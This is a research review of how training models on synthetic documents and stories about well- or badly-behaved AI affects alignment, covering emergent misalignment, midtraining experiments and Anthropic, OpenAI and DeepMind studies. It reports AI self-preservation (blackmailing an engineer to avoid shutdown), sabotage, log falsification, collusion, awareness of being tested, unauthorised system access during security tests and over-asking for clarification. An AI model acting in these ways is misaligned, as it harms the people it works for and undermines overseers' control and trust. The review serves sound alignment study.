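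The context of the training examples also matters, as the persona selection model predicts. If the user in the examples explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model malicious in general. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

The assistant becomes only partly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the change as broad but uneven across questions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and found misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, so most answers were not clearly malicious. The change is also easy to reverse, since Wang and colleagues restored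 good behaviour with a few hundred good examples.

Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that narrow training can shift an assistant's general character. It is weaker evidence about the effect of stories, because the training examples in these experiments showed the assistant itself behaving badly.

### How a model's learning differs from a child's

Bandura's account of observational learning begins with attention, and a child can ignore a programme or leave the room. A model doesn't choose its training text, and pretraining normally adjusts it on every token. Pretraining therefore processes a dull story about a helpful AI as thoroughly as an exciting one about a murderous AI. This removes one of the main reasons good programmes fail with children.

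However, a model is trained on villains in the same way as on heroes. To predict a thriller well, it has to predict the murderer's lines as accurately as the detective's, and disapproving of the murderer wouldn't improve its predictions. Bandura found that children copied an attacker less after seeing him punished. For a model, the punishment is more text to predict, from which it can learn that such attacks tend to be punished in stories. Learning this wouldn't obviously make the model itself less likely to attack anyone.

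A child also has a personality before she watches television. She knows that she isn't the character on the screen, and she may or may not want to be like him. During pretraining, a model has no settled character of its own to compare with the ones it reads about. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that this is a weakness of current methods, and that training should present all text as perceived by an "I", so that the model's values are tied to everything else it learns.

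Bandura's distinction between learning an act and performing it applies well to language models. A pretrained model has learned the behavior of many characters, both good and bad. Its safety depends on which of them it behaves like when it responds as the assistant.

### Acting as a character or describing one

A language model predicts text both when it writes a villain's lines in a story and when it answers a user. The two cases may differ in how closely the character resembles the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments that tested this with short stories in which one person helps another and all the characters are human.

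In the first, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, the helper gave good advice until the other person was insulting, then gave advice that sounded friendly but was subtly harmful. The assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user became rude, and in none when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. The test conversations covered situations that weren't in the stories.

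The result doesn't fit the persona selection model well. Someone who writes a story about a saboteur isn't usually a saboteur, so writing one should be weak evidence about the assistant's character, just as playing a bully doesn't make a child a bully. The comparison isn't exact, because the users in the training examples asked for a story without mentioning sabotage. But the assistant seems to have become more like a character in a story it wrote than like the sort of person who would write it.

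The researchers then gave a different model 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, one type of character started talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals in case one was easier to learn. As an assistant, the model copied the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it mostly switched to the dismissive characters' habit. It had learned both habits, much as Bandura's children had apparently learned attacks that they didn't perform.

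Resemblance can depend on things that developers wouldn't expect. In another experiment, the helpers differed only in their university, which the stories revealed through details like branded cups. The assistant copied the habits of helpers from elite universities 50% of the time and the habits of the other helpers 22% of the time.

The form of the text also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the malicious personas in their models. Many of these pages were about villains and domination. They cleaned up the pages, paired each with a question it might answer and fine-tuned models on the result. The models often became incoherent, but rarely malicious. They then had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these produced a misalignment rate of up to 10%, with little incoherence.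 The model that reached 10% had a rate of 4% when the same procedure used random pages. Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style was responsible.

Post-training can also tie the assistant to a particular character. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person moral reflections to about 10% of their pretraining documents, each after the same marker that later introduces the assistant's replies. The benefits shrank when the post-training answers didn't match the character in the reflections. A developer who wants stories to influence an assistant should therefore probably write about characters in a similar role, such as a conscientious librarian rather than a heroic knight, and then train the assistant to speak like them.

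### Is a new story a drop in the ocean?

The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, has responded to the charge that its stories of AI takeover could help cause one. It says that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean" because there are already thousands of stories about good and bad AIs, and millions about good and bad people.

This is a good defence of a single story, but it doesn't apply to a developer who can add billions of tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus of 500 billion tokens includes 0.5 billion about AIs making hard choices, and that 60% of these, or 0.3 billion, show bad choices. One new story of 5,000 tokens about a good choice would reduce the bad share from 60% to 59.9994%. Adding 5 billion tokens of good choices would reduce it to

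0.3 ÷ (0.5 + 5) ≈ 5%

although the new text is only about 1% of the whole corpus. What matters here is how much text there already is on the same subject.

The calculation doesn't imply that the assistant would behave badly 5% of the time, because a model can learn that AIs are usually good in one kind of document and bad in another. *Story Imprinting* also suggests that an assistant resembles human helpers. If text about them counts too, the body of relevant text is much larger, and 5 billion tokens would change it less.

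A stronger objection, from the AI Futures Project, is that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not much like the robots of science fiction. One reader replied that a model may still fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover. Those are also the situations where developers would most need good role models to work.

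## Do models behave better after training on accounts of well-behaved AI?

Models choose better actions in multiple-choice questions after training on accounts of well-behaved AIs, at least when the accounts resemble the questions. It's less clear whether they behave better in realistic conversations and tasks. When OpenAI tested this on a more capable model, accounts of good AIs and accounts of bad AIs often had similar effects.

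### Good and bad accounts of the same dilemmas

Tice and colleagues compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most mentions of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described well-behaved AIs for one model and badly behaved AIs for the other.

A typical test question asks the model to imagine designing its own successor. The model can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to the model's own values while appearing to comply. Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 came from a textbook.

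For each article question, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The researchers generated none for the textbook questions, so those are the better test of transfer. The table gives misalignment rates before post-training.

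| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad accounts added | 51% | 40% |
| Good accounts added | 9% | 6% |

Accounts of well-behaved AI helped almost as much on the textbook questions as on the others, so the trained model had not just memorised answers. But this is still near transfer, because a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dangers, such as AIs that deceive people or seek power.

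A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so a rate of 45% shows little tendency to misbehave. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most likely to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so this bias pulls the score towards 50% whatever the model's values are. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models choosing more on the basis of the answers' content. This can't explain all of the improvement, because a model only gets down to 9% by consistently preferring the good action.

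Tice and colleagues also gave the models a personality test. Before post-training, the model trained on accounts of well-behaved AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the one trained on ordinary text. The two hardly differed on broad traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, and post-training removed most of the differences between them. The accounts seem to have taught the model how AIs act in a certain kind of dilemma more than they gave it a generally kinder disposition.

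### Why did long fiction work so much less well?

The documents in the main experiment were short, averaging about 740 tokens, and few were the kind of story Silverbook had proposed. Tice and colleagues tested long fiction separately, partly with stories from Silverbook's team.

The first of two training collections contained 5,219 works of public-domain fiction, rewritten to include an admirable AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The rewritten works averaged about 170,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. The second collection contained 28,872 stories of about 12,000 tokens each, in which a virtuous character follows a list of moral principles. The character's name was a new token, so the model had no earlier associations with it.

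The researchers added this material during midtraining to models whose training text had already gone through the AI filter. Short documents about the test dilemmas cut the misalignment rate on article questions from 31% to 2%. Both collections of fiction did much worse. A lack of text doesn't explain this, since the rewritten novels came to 881 million tokens and the short documents to about 500 million.

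The researchers also found that when they told a model it was the virtuous character, it chose better than the model trained on ordinary text. But the filter alone had already lowered the misalignment rate, so this comparison doesn't show that the stories helped.

Tice and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The short documents closely resembled the test questions and were almost entirely about what an AI did and why. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, and the AI often wasn't the main character in these stories. It may also be too hard for a model of this size to apply a story about a loyal companion on a raft to a decision about sabotaging its successor.

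If the novels failed because they contained too little about the AI, writers could give it more decisions to make. But if the short documents succeeded because they resembled the test, the fall from 45% to 9% overstates how much better a model would behave in situations that nobody had written about. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by turning the same dilemmas into both long stories and short reports.

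Mares found larger effects when the test resembled what children had watched, which makes the resemblance explanation plausible. But she compared different studies, whereas here the same researchers gave the same test after both kinds of text.

### Does it help to remove the bad examples?

Filtering lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 31%, which supports TurnTrout's suspicion that ordinary text about AI makes models worse. But the filter was crude. It removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including any that mentioned "Anthropic" or "transformer" and a podcast excerpt that mostly advertised a free course on professional networking. The filtered model may therefore have behaved better for reasons unrelated to stories about evil AI.

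Filtering also added little when the training data included the good accounts. Before post-training, the rate on article questions was 4% with both and 9% with the good accounts alone. After post-training, the rates were 7% and 9%.

All the models went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million sample conversations and then about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers then told the models they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants and tested them again. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action in 34% of cases, the model trained on filtered text in 28%, and the model trained on accounts of well-behaved AI in 9%. The gap between the first and last models was about 25 points, down from 36 before post-training.

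Without that instruction, the rate for the model trained on good accounts was 13%, slightly higher than before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing dangerous or abusive requests from users, while the test was about AIs escaping human control.

They also gave the test to some publicly available models of similar size. With the same instruction, Olmo 3 had a rate of 13% and its predecessor, Olmo 2, 8%, although neither had trained on these documents. Both differ from the experimental models in many ways, including far more training text, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it suggests that accounts of well-behaved AI help less when the rest of a model's training is better.

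Most surprisingly, the model trained on accounts of badly behaved AI had a rate of only 21% after post-training, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad conduct may have made it easier to correct in post-training.

They took this idea from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of abusive language. Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. An automatic rater then scored the models' writing for toxicity from 0 to 100.

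The 4chan text initially made the model more toxic. On one set of prompts, the clean model had a toxicity score of 41 and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 50. But after training on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 39 and the other scored 27. The gap was larger when the researchers adjusted the models' activations to suppress toxicity. With a weak adjustment, the scores were 36 and 16, and the two models remained about equally good at predicting ordinary text.

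Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on little abusive text may represent abuse with much the same activations as unrelated concepts, so suppressing one disturbs the others. More examples give abuse a more distinct representation, which is easier to target. With more than 10% 4chan text, however, the adjusted models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean one. The benefit also depended on the method, since training on sample answers alone left the two models almost equal, at 39 and 38.

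The finding may not carry over to bad conduct by AIs, because an insult is recognisable from its wording, whereas an AI's decision to deceive its developers may look polite. It is still a reason to test filters before relying on them, and to judge their effects after post-training rather than before.

### Early or late in training?

Late additions take much less compute to experiment with, so Tice and colleagues also tried adding documents only during midtraining, or only in a final stage of a billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. Each option used about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding it throughout. The table gives misalignment rates on the article questions, with the "helpful, honest and harmless" instruction after post-training.

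| When the documents were added | Good accounts, before → after post-training | Bad accounts, before → after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% → 9% | 51% → 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% → 14% | 67% → 42% |
| Final stage only | 1% → 9% | 74% → 43% |

Before post-training, the accounts added latest in training had the largest effect, whether they improved or worsened behavior, much as political advertisements persuade most just after people see them. After post-training, models given good accounts only in the final stage behaved as well as models given them throughout, and this approach used a fraction of the resources.

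Bad accounts added late, however, left models worse behaved than ordinary text did, even after post-training. If bad examples do help a model by giving it a clearer representation of bad conduct, they apparently have to come early. Tice and colleagues don't have a full explanation. The result is harder to explain because the model trained on bad accounts throughout improved sharply at the start of midtraining, while still training on them.

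Minder and colleagues found a much greater advantage for starting early. They added their moral reflections either from the start of pretraining or only near the end, then tested the models on dilemmas that the training text had not targeted. In models with 3 billion parameters, early reflections reduced risky choices by 19 percentage points more than late ones, which were no better than ordinary training. In smaller models with less training, the difference was only about 4 points. Late reflections were still enough to help models refuse harmful requests from users who tried to trick them.

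Both results would make sense if late text can teach a model what to do in familiar situations but early text is needed for values that apply more widely. The test by Tice and colleagues closely resembled their documents, so it couldn't have detected that difference. But reflections on ordinary web pages also differ from accounts of AIs, and the kind of text may matter as much as the timing.

### Lost abilities and emergent misalignment

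Training on good accounts slightly reduced ability. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the average score was 49% with ordinary text, 45% with good accounts throughout and 47% with either kind of late addition. With good accounts throughout, scores fell by 11 points on both easy science questions (from 85% to 74%) and everyday physical reasoning (from 66% to 55%). The model trained on bad accounts throughout scored 54% on physical reasoning, so the drop there probably has little to do with whether the AIs in the documents behaved well.

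These results could also be due to chance, since Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture. The fall from 45% to 9% is too large to dismiss as chance. The rise from 45% to 51% after training on accounts of badly behaved AI is less certain, especially since it didn't appear on the textbook questions.

Training on good accounts also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly malicious, and none of the four training mixtures was consistently safer than the others. One model trained on good accounts recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

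The persona selection model predicts that training on accounts of well-behaved AI should make an assistant harder to corrupt, but this experiment may have been too severe to detect the effect. Thousands of harmful answers could overwhelm even a very strong expectation that the assistant is good. Measuring how many harmful answers are needed to corrupt it would be more informative. Some of the same researchers later tried a different remedy, in which documents taught the model that bad conduct belongs only in a specially labelled context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced emergent misalignment in a model with 120 billion parameters, but not reliably in a smaller or a larger one, and that it was no better than a simpler method that uses instructions.

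### OpenAI's test in realistic situations

The models in the original experiment weren't capable enough for tests much harder than two-option questions. In March 2026, OpenAI tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 model that reasons in writing before it answers. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of this model. After pretraining, the first was trained on 230,000 accounts of well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), the second was trained on as many accounts of badly behaved AI, and the third skipped this stage.

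All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with rewards for correct answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the accounts.

On the original two-option questions, the version trained on good accounts did best and the one trained on bad accounts did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three versions chose the good action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

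The order did not hold across seven tests of conversation. These included tests of whether the model followed OpenAI's rules of conduct, whether it deceived users in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five of the seven, models trained on good and bad accounts had similar results. Models trained on good accounts did better on the blackmail test but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

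Both versions did at least as well on all seven tests as the version with no accounts. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misconduct make the subject more salient to a model, whether or not the AI in them misbehaves, and that the model may then learn good conduct more easily from rewards. This explanation would fit the findings about 4chan text. It would also mean that an admirable character adds little to a story's effect on the model, and that a cautionary tale might work just as well.

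A less encouraging possibility is that a model trained on many documents about AIs in tempting situations behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI did not measure whether this happened.

The remaining tests used the models as agents. Some gave them chances to break rules secretly, and others set coding problems they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly. The version trained on accounts of well-behaved AI had the best results on tests for falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but the worst on checking long documents.

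This is the best evidence so far against relying on these particular documents, but it doesn't rule out the general approach. OpenAI added them only after pretraining and may have used too few. The models also had no safety training. If post-training selects which character the assistant becomes, training on mathematics would do little to select the conscientious AI in the documents. Safety training might have selected that character, though it might also have made all three versions behave so well that the documents no longer made a difference.

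### Documents about the model itself

Google DeepMind had more success with documents that described its own model by name. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, published in June 2026, describes how the company trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented emails, blog posts and forum threads from a world in which Gemini has a set of good traits. The company also trained it on sample conversations in which the assistant shows those traits.

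The researchers chose tests that differed from the training material. In one, the model played a therapist while another model, playing a client with delusions, tried to get it to agree with the delusions. In another, it worked as an agent with access to email and faced a threat to its autonomy. The documents improved results on most of the tests, often adding to the benefit of the sample conversations, which helped on every test.

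Achieving this result took weeks of failed attempts, many of which severely damaged the model's other abilities. Some early versions could list the traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation, much as children in the donation experiments could approve of generosity without practising it.

The researchers also found that many of their documents had the same plot, in which someone criticises Gemini for what it did and then realises that Gemini was right. They suspected that this sent a confused message, and told the model that wrote the documents to avoid it. Mares and Acosta had found a similar problem with cartoons in which characters are hostile to a newcomer before they accept him. But Google DeepMind changed several other things at about the same time, including how thoroughly it criticised and rewrote each document. It didn't test the changes separately, so the plot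 may have had nothing to do with the failures.

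## Does explaining the reasons work better than showing good conduct?

Training examples that explain why an action is right seem to improve a model's behaviour more than examples that only show the action. The best evidence comes from Anthropic researchers, who compared several kinds of training text on the same tests. But the examples with better explanations also differed in other ways, so the explanations may not account for the whole improvement.

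The research in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began after Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's behavior to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations with users. But in the blackmail test, the model acts on its own, reading and sending emails. They suggest that in such unfamiliar situations a model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and relies on what it learned about AIs in stories during pretraining. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

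### Refusing with and without reasons

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like those in the three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. Fine-tuning on these responses reduced the model's average misalignment rate surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%.

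They then generated new responses with a prompt that also instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. They deleted this instruction before training, so the model learned to respond this way without it. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

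The AI behaves well in both sets of examples. In one response written without the instruction, an AI that inspects damaged propellers has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It dwells on its own goals and the rival's poor safety record before declining. In a response written with the instruction, an AI with a similar opportunity reasons that changing the performance data would be falsification. It also says the comparison with its rival is unfair and decides to object through the proper channels.

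The persona selection model gives one reason to expect explanations to matter. An AI might refuse to sabotage a rival because it values honesty, because it fears getting caught, or because it is busy with another task. The refusal alone fits all three characters, and a good explanation shows which one the assistant is.

The result could have at least two other causes. The instruction may have changed what the AI did as well as what it said, since objecting openly is a different action from ignoring a temptation. The plain refusals were also typical of what the model already wrote, so training on them may have changed it little. A cleaner experiment would keep the actions in each response the same and vary only the explanation.

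### Advice to people facing dilemmas

A model trained on situations like those in a test may pass the test and still behave badly elsewhere, so the researchers looked for training text very different from the tests. The most effective was a set of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant's answers follow Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have.

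In one conversation, a security engineer at a power company asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and attackers are exploiting the delay while staff decide. But the company set that limit after an automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a number, saying the people who run the grid should decide. It asks what went wrong in the earlier incident and suggests letting the defences act without approval only when the action is easy to reverse and affects little.

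The table compares the advice with the other training examples. Each rate is an average over the same three tests.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

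Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of refusals, with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall misbehaviour score on a broader automated assessment. This looks like far transfer, since advising an engineer about a power grid has little in common with deciding whether to blackmail an engineer.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, then reviewed the whole conversation and rewrote the answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no advice. The first drafts probably gave reasons too, so giving reasons alone doesn't seem to be enough.

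The researchers tried many versions of the training data and judged them largely by the same three tests, which weakens these experiments. If you pick the version that scores best out of many, its score will tend to exaggerate how good it is. The broader assessment is less prone to this problem.

Anthropic's released models provide some further support. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to benefit from the newer methods. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training examples may not be responsible for the difference in behavior.

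### Teaching the constitution through documents

If good advice works because it teaches principles, teaching the principles directly might work too. The researchers had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other synthetic documents about its constitution. To keep the documents varied, Claude listed about a hundred types and divided them into several thousand narrower ones, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Some documents criticise the constitution, but the instructions ruled out any example of Claude violating it, because a model might learn from such examples that it behaves this way.

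The researchers trained a pretrained model on these documents, then on a general set of sample conversations. A large collection that emphasized positive stories about AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, in models with little other safety training, so they aren't comparable with the rates in the table. Training on the documents also took far more text than training on the advice, and the blackmail rate was still falling as the collection approached 350 million tokens.

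The form of the text also mattered. The model learned less about the constitution when the researchers turned each document into a question from a user and an answer from the assistant. They suggest that pretraining accustoms models to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation may only teach a model that the assistant says such things, or even that the assistant makes them up. They acknowledge that they don't fully understand the difference.

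### Stories that narrate a character's thoughts

Stories alone also helped. In an early experiment, training on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow the constitution significantly reduced the misalignment rate, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other tests.

They later wrote about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, that narrate the AI's inner reasoning and feelings as well as its actions. The AIs in these stories set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and many of the stories contain nothing more dramatic. Adding the stories to the earlier documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A rate of 30%, for example, would fall to between 10% and 23%.

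These stories averaged about 2,500 tokens and focused on how the AI made decisions, which may be why they worked better than the long fiction Tice and colleagues tested on much smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues think the portrayal of good mental health matters, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well. Training a model on the same stories without the inner monologue would help settle this.

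The researchers also checked whether the benefit of the constitution documents would survive reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own responses and receives rewards for good ones. They rewarded four versions of a smaller Claude model for avoiding harm. Three had been trained on the documents, and these still behaved better than the fourth afterward. But the rewards encouraged much the same conduct as the documents, so this was an easier test than rewarding a model only for finishing its tasks.

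### Knowing the values and acting on them

A model could learn to recite its constitution without following it. Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which is some evidence against this. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text might improve recall and behaviour separately.

The researchers also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The model may therefore have learned some of the constitution as facts about a character called Claude, without fully adopting that character as its own.

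Google DeepMind measured this gap more directly in its work on Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions of the model could list good traits before they reliably showed them. To test knowledge, the researchers gave the model abstract tasks, such as listing five principles that language models should follow when talking to people, and scored how well the answers matched the traits. Training on documents improved these scores much more than training on sample conversations did, but the conversations changed behaviour more reliably.

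Google DeepMind's conversations also consisted of advice on difficult problems, so their success partly replicates Anthropic's result. The replication is not fully independent, because Google DeepMind copied much of Anthropic's procedure. Both companies found that criticising and rewriting the first drafts was the most important step.

The documents damaged Gemini's other abilities at first, possibly because the researchers started from a model that was already an assistant. The damage also made the tests hard to interpret, because a model that can no longer send emails can't send a blackmail email, whatever its dispositions. Starting from a pretrained model instead seemed to help.

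Reasons may have helped too, although Google DeepMind didn't test their effect separately. Before writing each successful document, the researchers specified which trait Gemini would show, how it would show it and why that was an example of the trait. The most effective description of the traits also explained how to balance them against one another and when to ignore them.

### When a lesson becomes a habit

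Good examples can also teach a model to overuse a helpful behavior. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on conversations in which it did. Each conversation was reasonable, but the model started asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Gemini had learned much too broad a lesson, the opposite mistake from that of the kindergartners who learned to be kind to three-legged dogs.

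The researchers' explanation is that if almost every example shows a trait in a situation that calls for it, a model can predict the examples just as well by showing the trait everywhere, without learning when it is appropriate. Mixing in ordinary conversations helped, presumably because they include many requests that don't call for any of the traits.

The model also copied habits unrelated to the intended lesson. More than a fifth of the sample conversations opened with the assistant validating the user's feelings. The researchers suspected that this made Gemini more willing to agree with delusions, so they removed those conversations and trained the model again. It validated users' feelings less often (20% of the time, down from 26%) but was no less likely to agree with delusions. A safety test can therefore miss a habit the model has learned, which is a reason to check the examples for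 repeated patterns before training on them.

### How widely does the training apply?

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team, which studies the computations inside models, gave a less optimistic assessment. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

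This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training fails to transfer. They reported what worked best after many attempts, on tests they already knew about, while Lindsey described what often happens. But Lindsey's account suggests that the transfer from advice to blackmail is closer to the exception than the rule.

The training's limits also showed in the summer of 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two problems with the models' alignment. The first, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, is close to what the blackmail and sabotage tests were designed to detect. The second, motivated reasoning, is a particular concern for any method that teaches a model to give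 reasons, because a model that is good at ethical argument may also be good at justifying what it was going to do anyway.

The incidents don't show that the training was useless. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and nobody knows what the same models would have done without the training.

It may also become harder to tell whether a model acts for the reasons it gives. In Kutasov and colleagues' training examples, "reasoning" means the explanation the assistant gives the user, which might not match the computation that produced its choice. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to detect misaligned reasoning from a model's activations, even when the model doesn't write it out.

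## Do the effects on models survive later training?

The effects of training documents on a model's behaviour sometimes survive later training. But a modest amount of unrelated training can weaken them, and a few examples that favour different behaviour can reverse them. Values introduced from the start of pretraining may last longer than values added near the end, although the evidence comes from small models and the studies disagree.

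### Compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals partly because ordinary post-training does little to target it. If later training neither encourages nor discourages a value, a decline in that value is more likely to come from forgetting than from a conflict with the later training.

Researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an assistant from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, built around the claim that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions about animals, paired with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to animals.

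The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and urban planning. Another model judged the answers on criteria such as whether they mentioned serious harm to animals that the question had left out.

| Unrelated examples since the animal training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
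| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first 2,500 examples removed most of the documents' advantage. After that, both models' scores rose, and the other model caught up with the one trained on documents. Ordinary instruction training alone raised a pretrained Llama's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%, so the test partly measures how well a model answers questions. The fall from 77% to 48% is therefore better evidence of forgetting than the tie at the end.

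The experiment also can't show that documents teach values better than questions and answers do, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the answers only 0.19 million.

One side effect, greater compassion towards people, lasted longer. The difference between a model trained on the animal documents and one trained on documents about urban density remained significant after unrelated instruction training, though the test had only 15 questions.

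Tice and colleagues had found that the effects of their documents survived post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the results differ because Tice and colleagues added their documents before the model became an assistant. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gives some reason to think that this order matters. It reports that training a finished assistant on synthetic documents makes its preferences less coherent. Training the pretrained version on the documents, then transferring the resulting changes to the finished assistant, avoided much of this damage.

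Order can't be the whole explanation, though. In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from the pretrained version of Llama, and ordinary instruction training still greatly reduced its compassion.

### Following a charter or maximising profit

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training does concern the conduct that the documents describe. They invented a world of trading ships so that models would have few existing associations with it. In this world, an AI clerk receives a list of voyages and crews and assigns a crew to each voyage.

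The clerk could follow a charter, which never mentions cost. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, any specialty the voyage requires and fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. Alternatively, the clerk could maximise profit by always hiring the cheapest crew.

The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about clerks who maximise profit. After general instruction training, both copies trained on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew, so the models learned how to do the task without being shown which principle to follow.

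The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two principles conflict. The first copy chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents determined what the models learned from identical examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using documents about the principles a developer wants its model to follow.

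Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with decisions in which the clerk violated the charter by hiring the cheapest crew. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. In the reverse experiment, making 2% of the examples favour the charter reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

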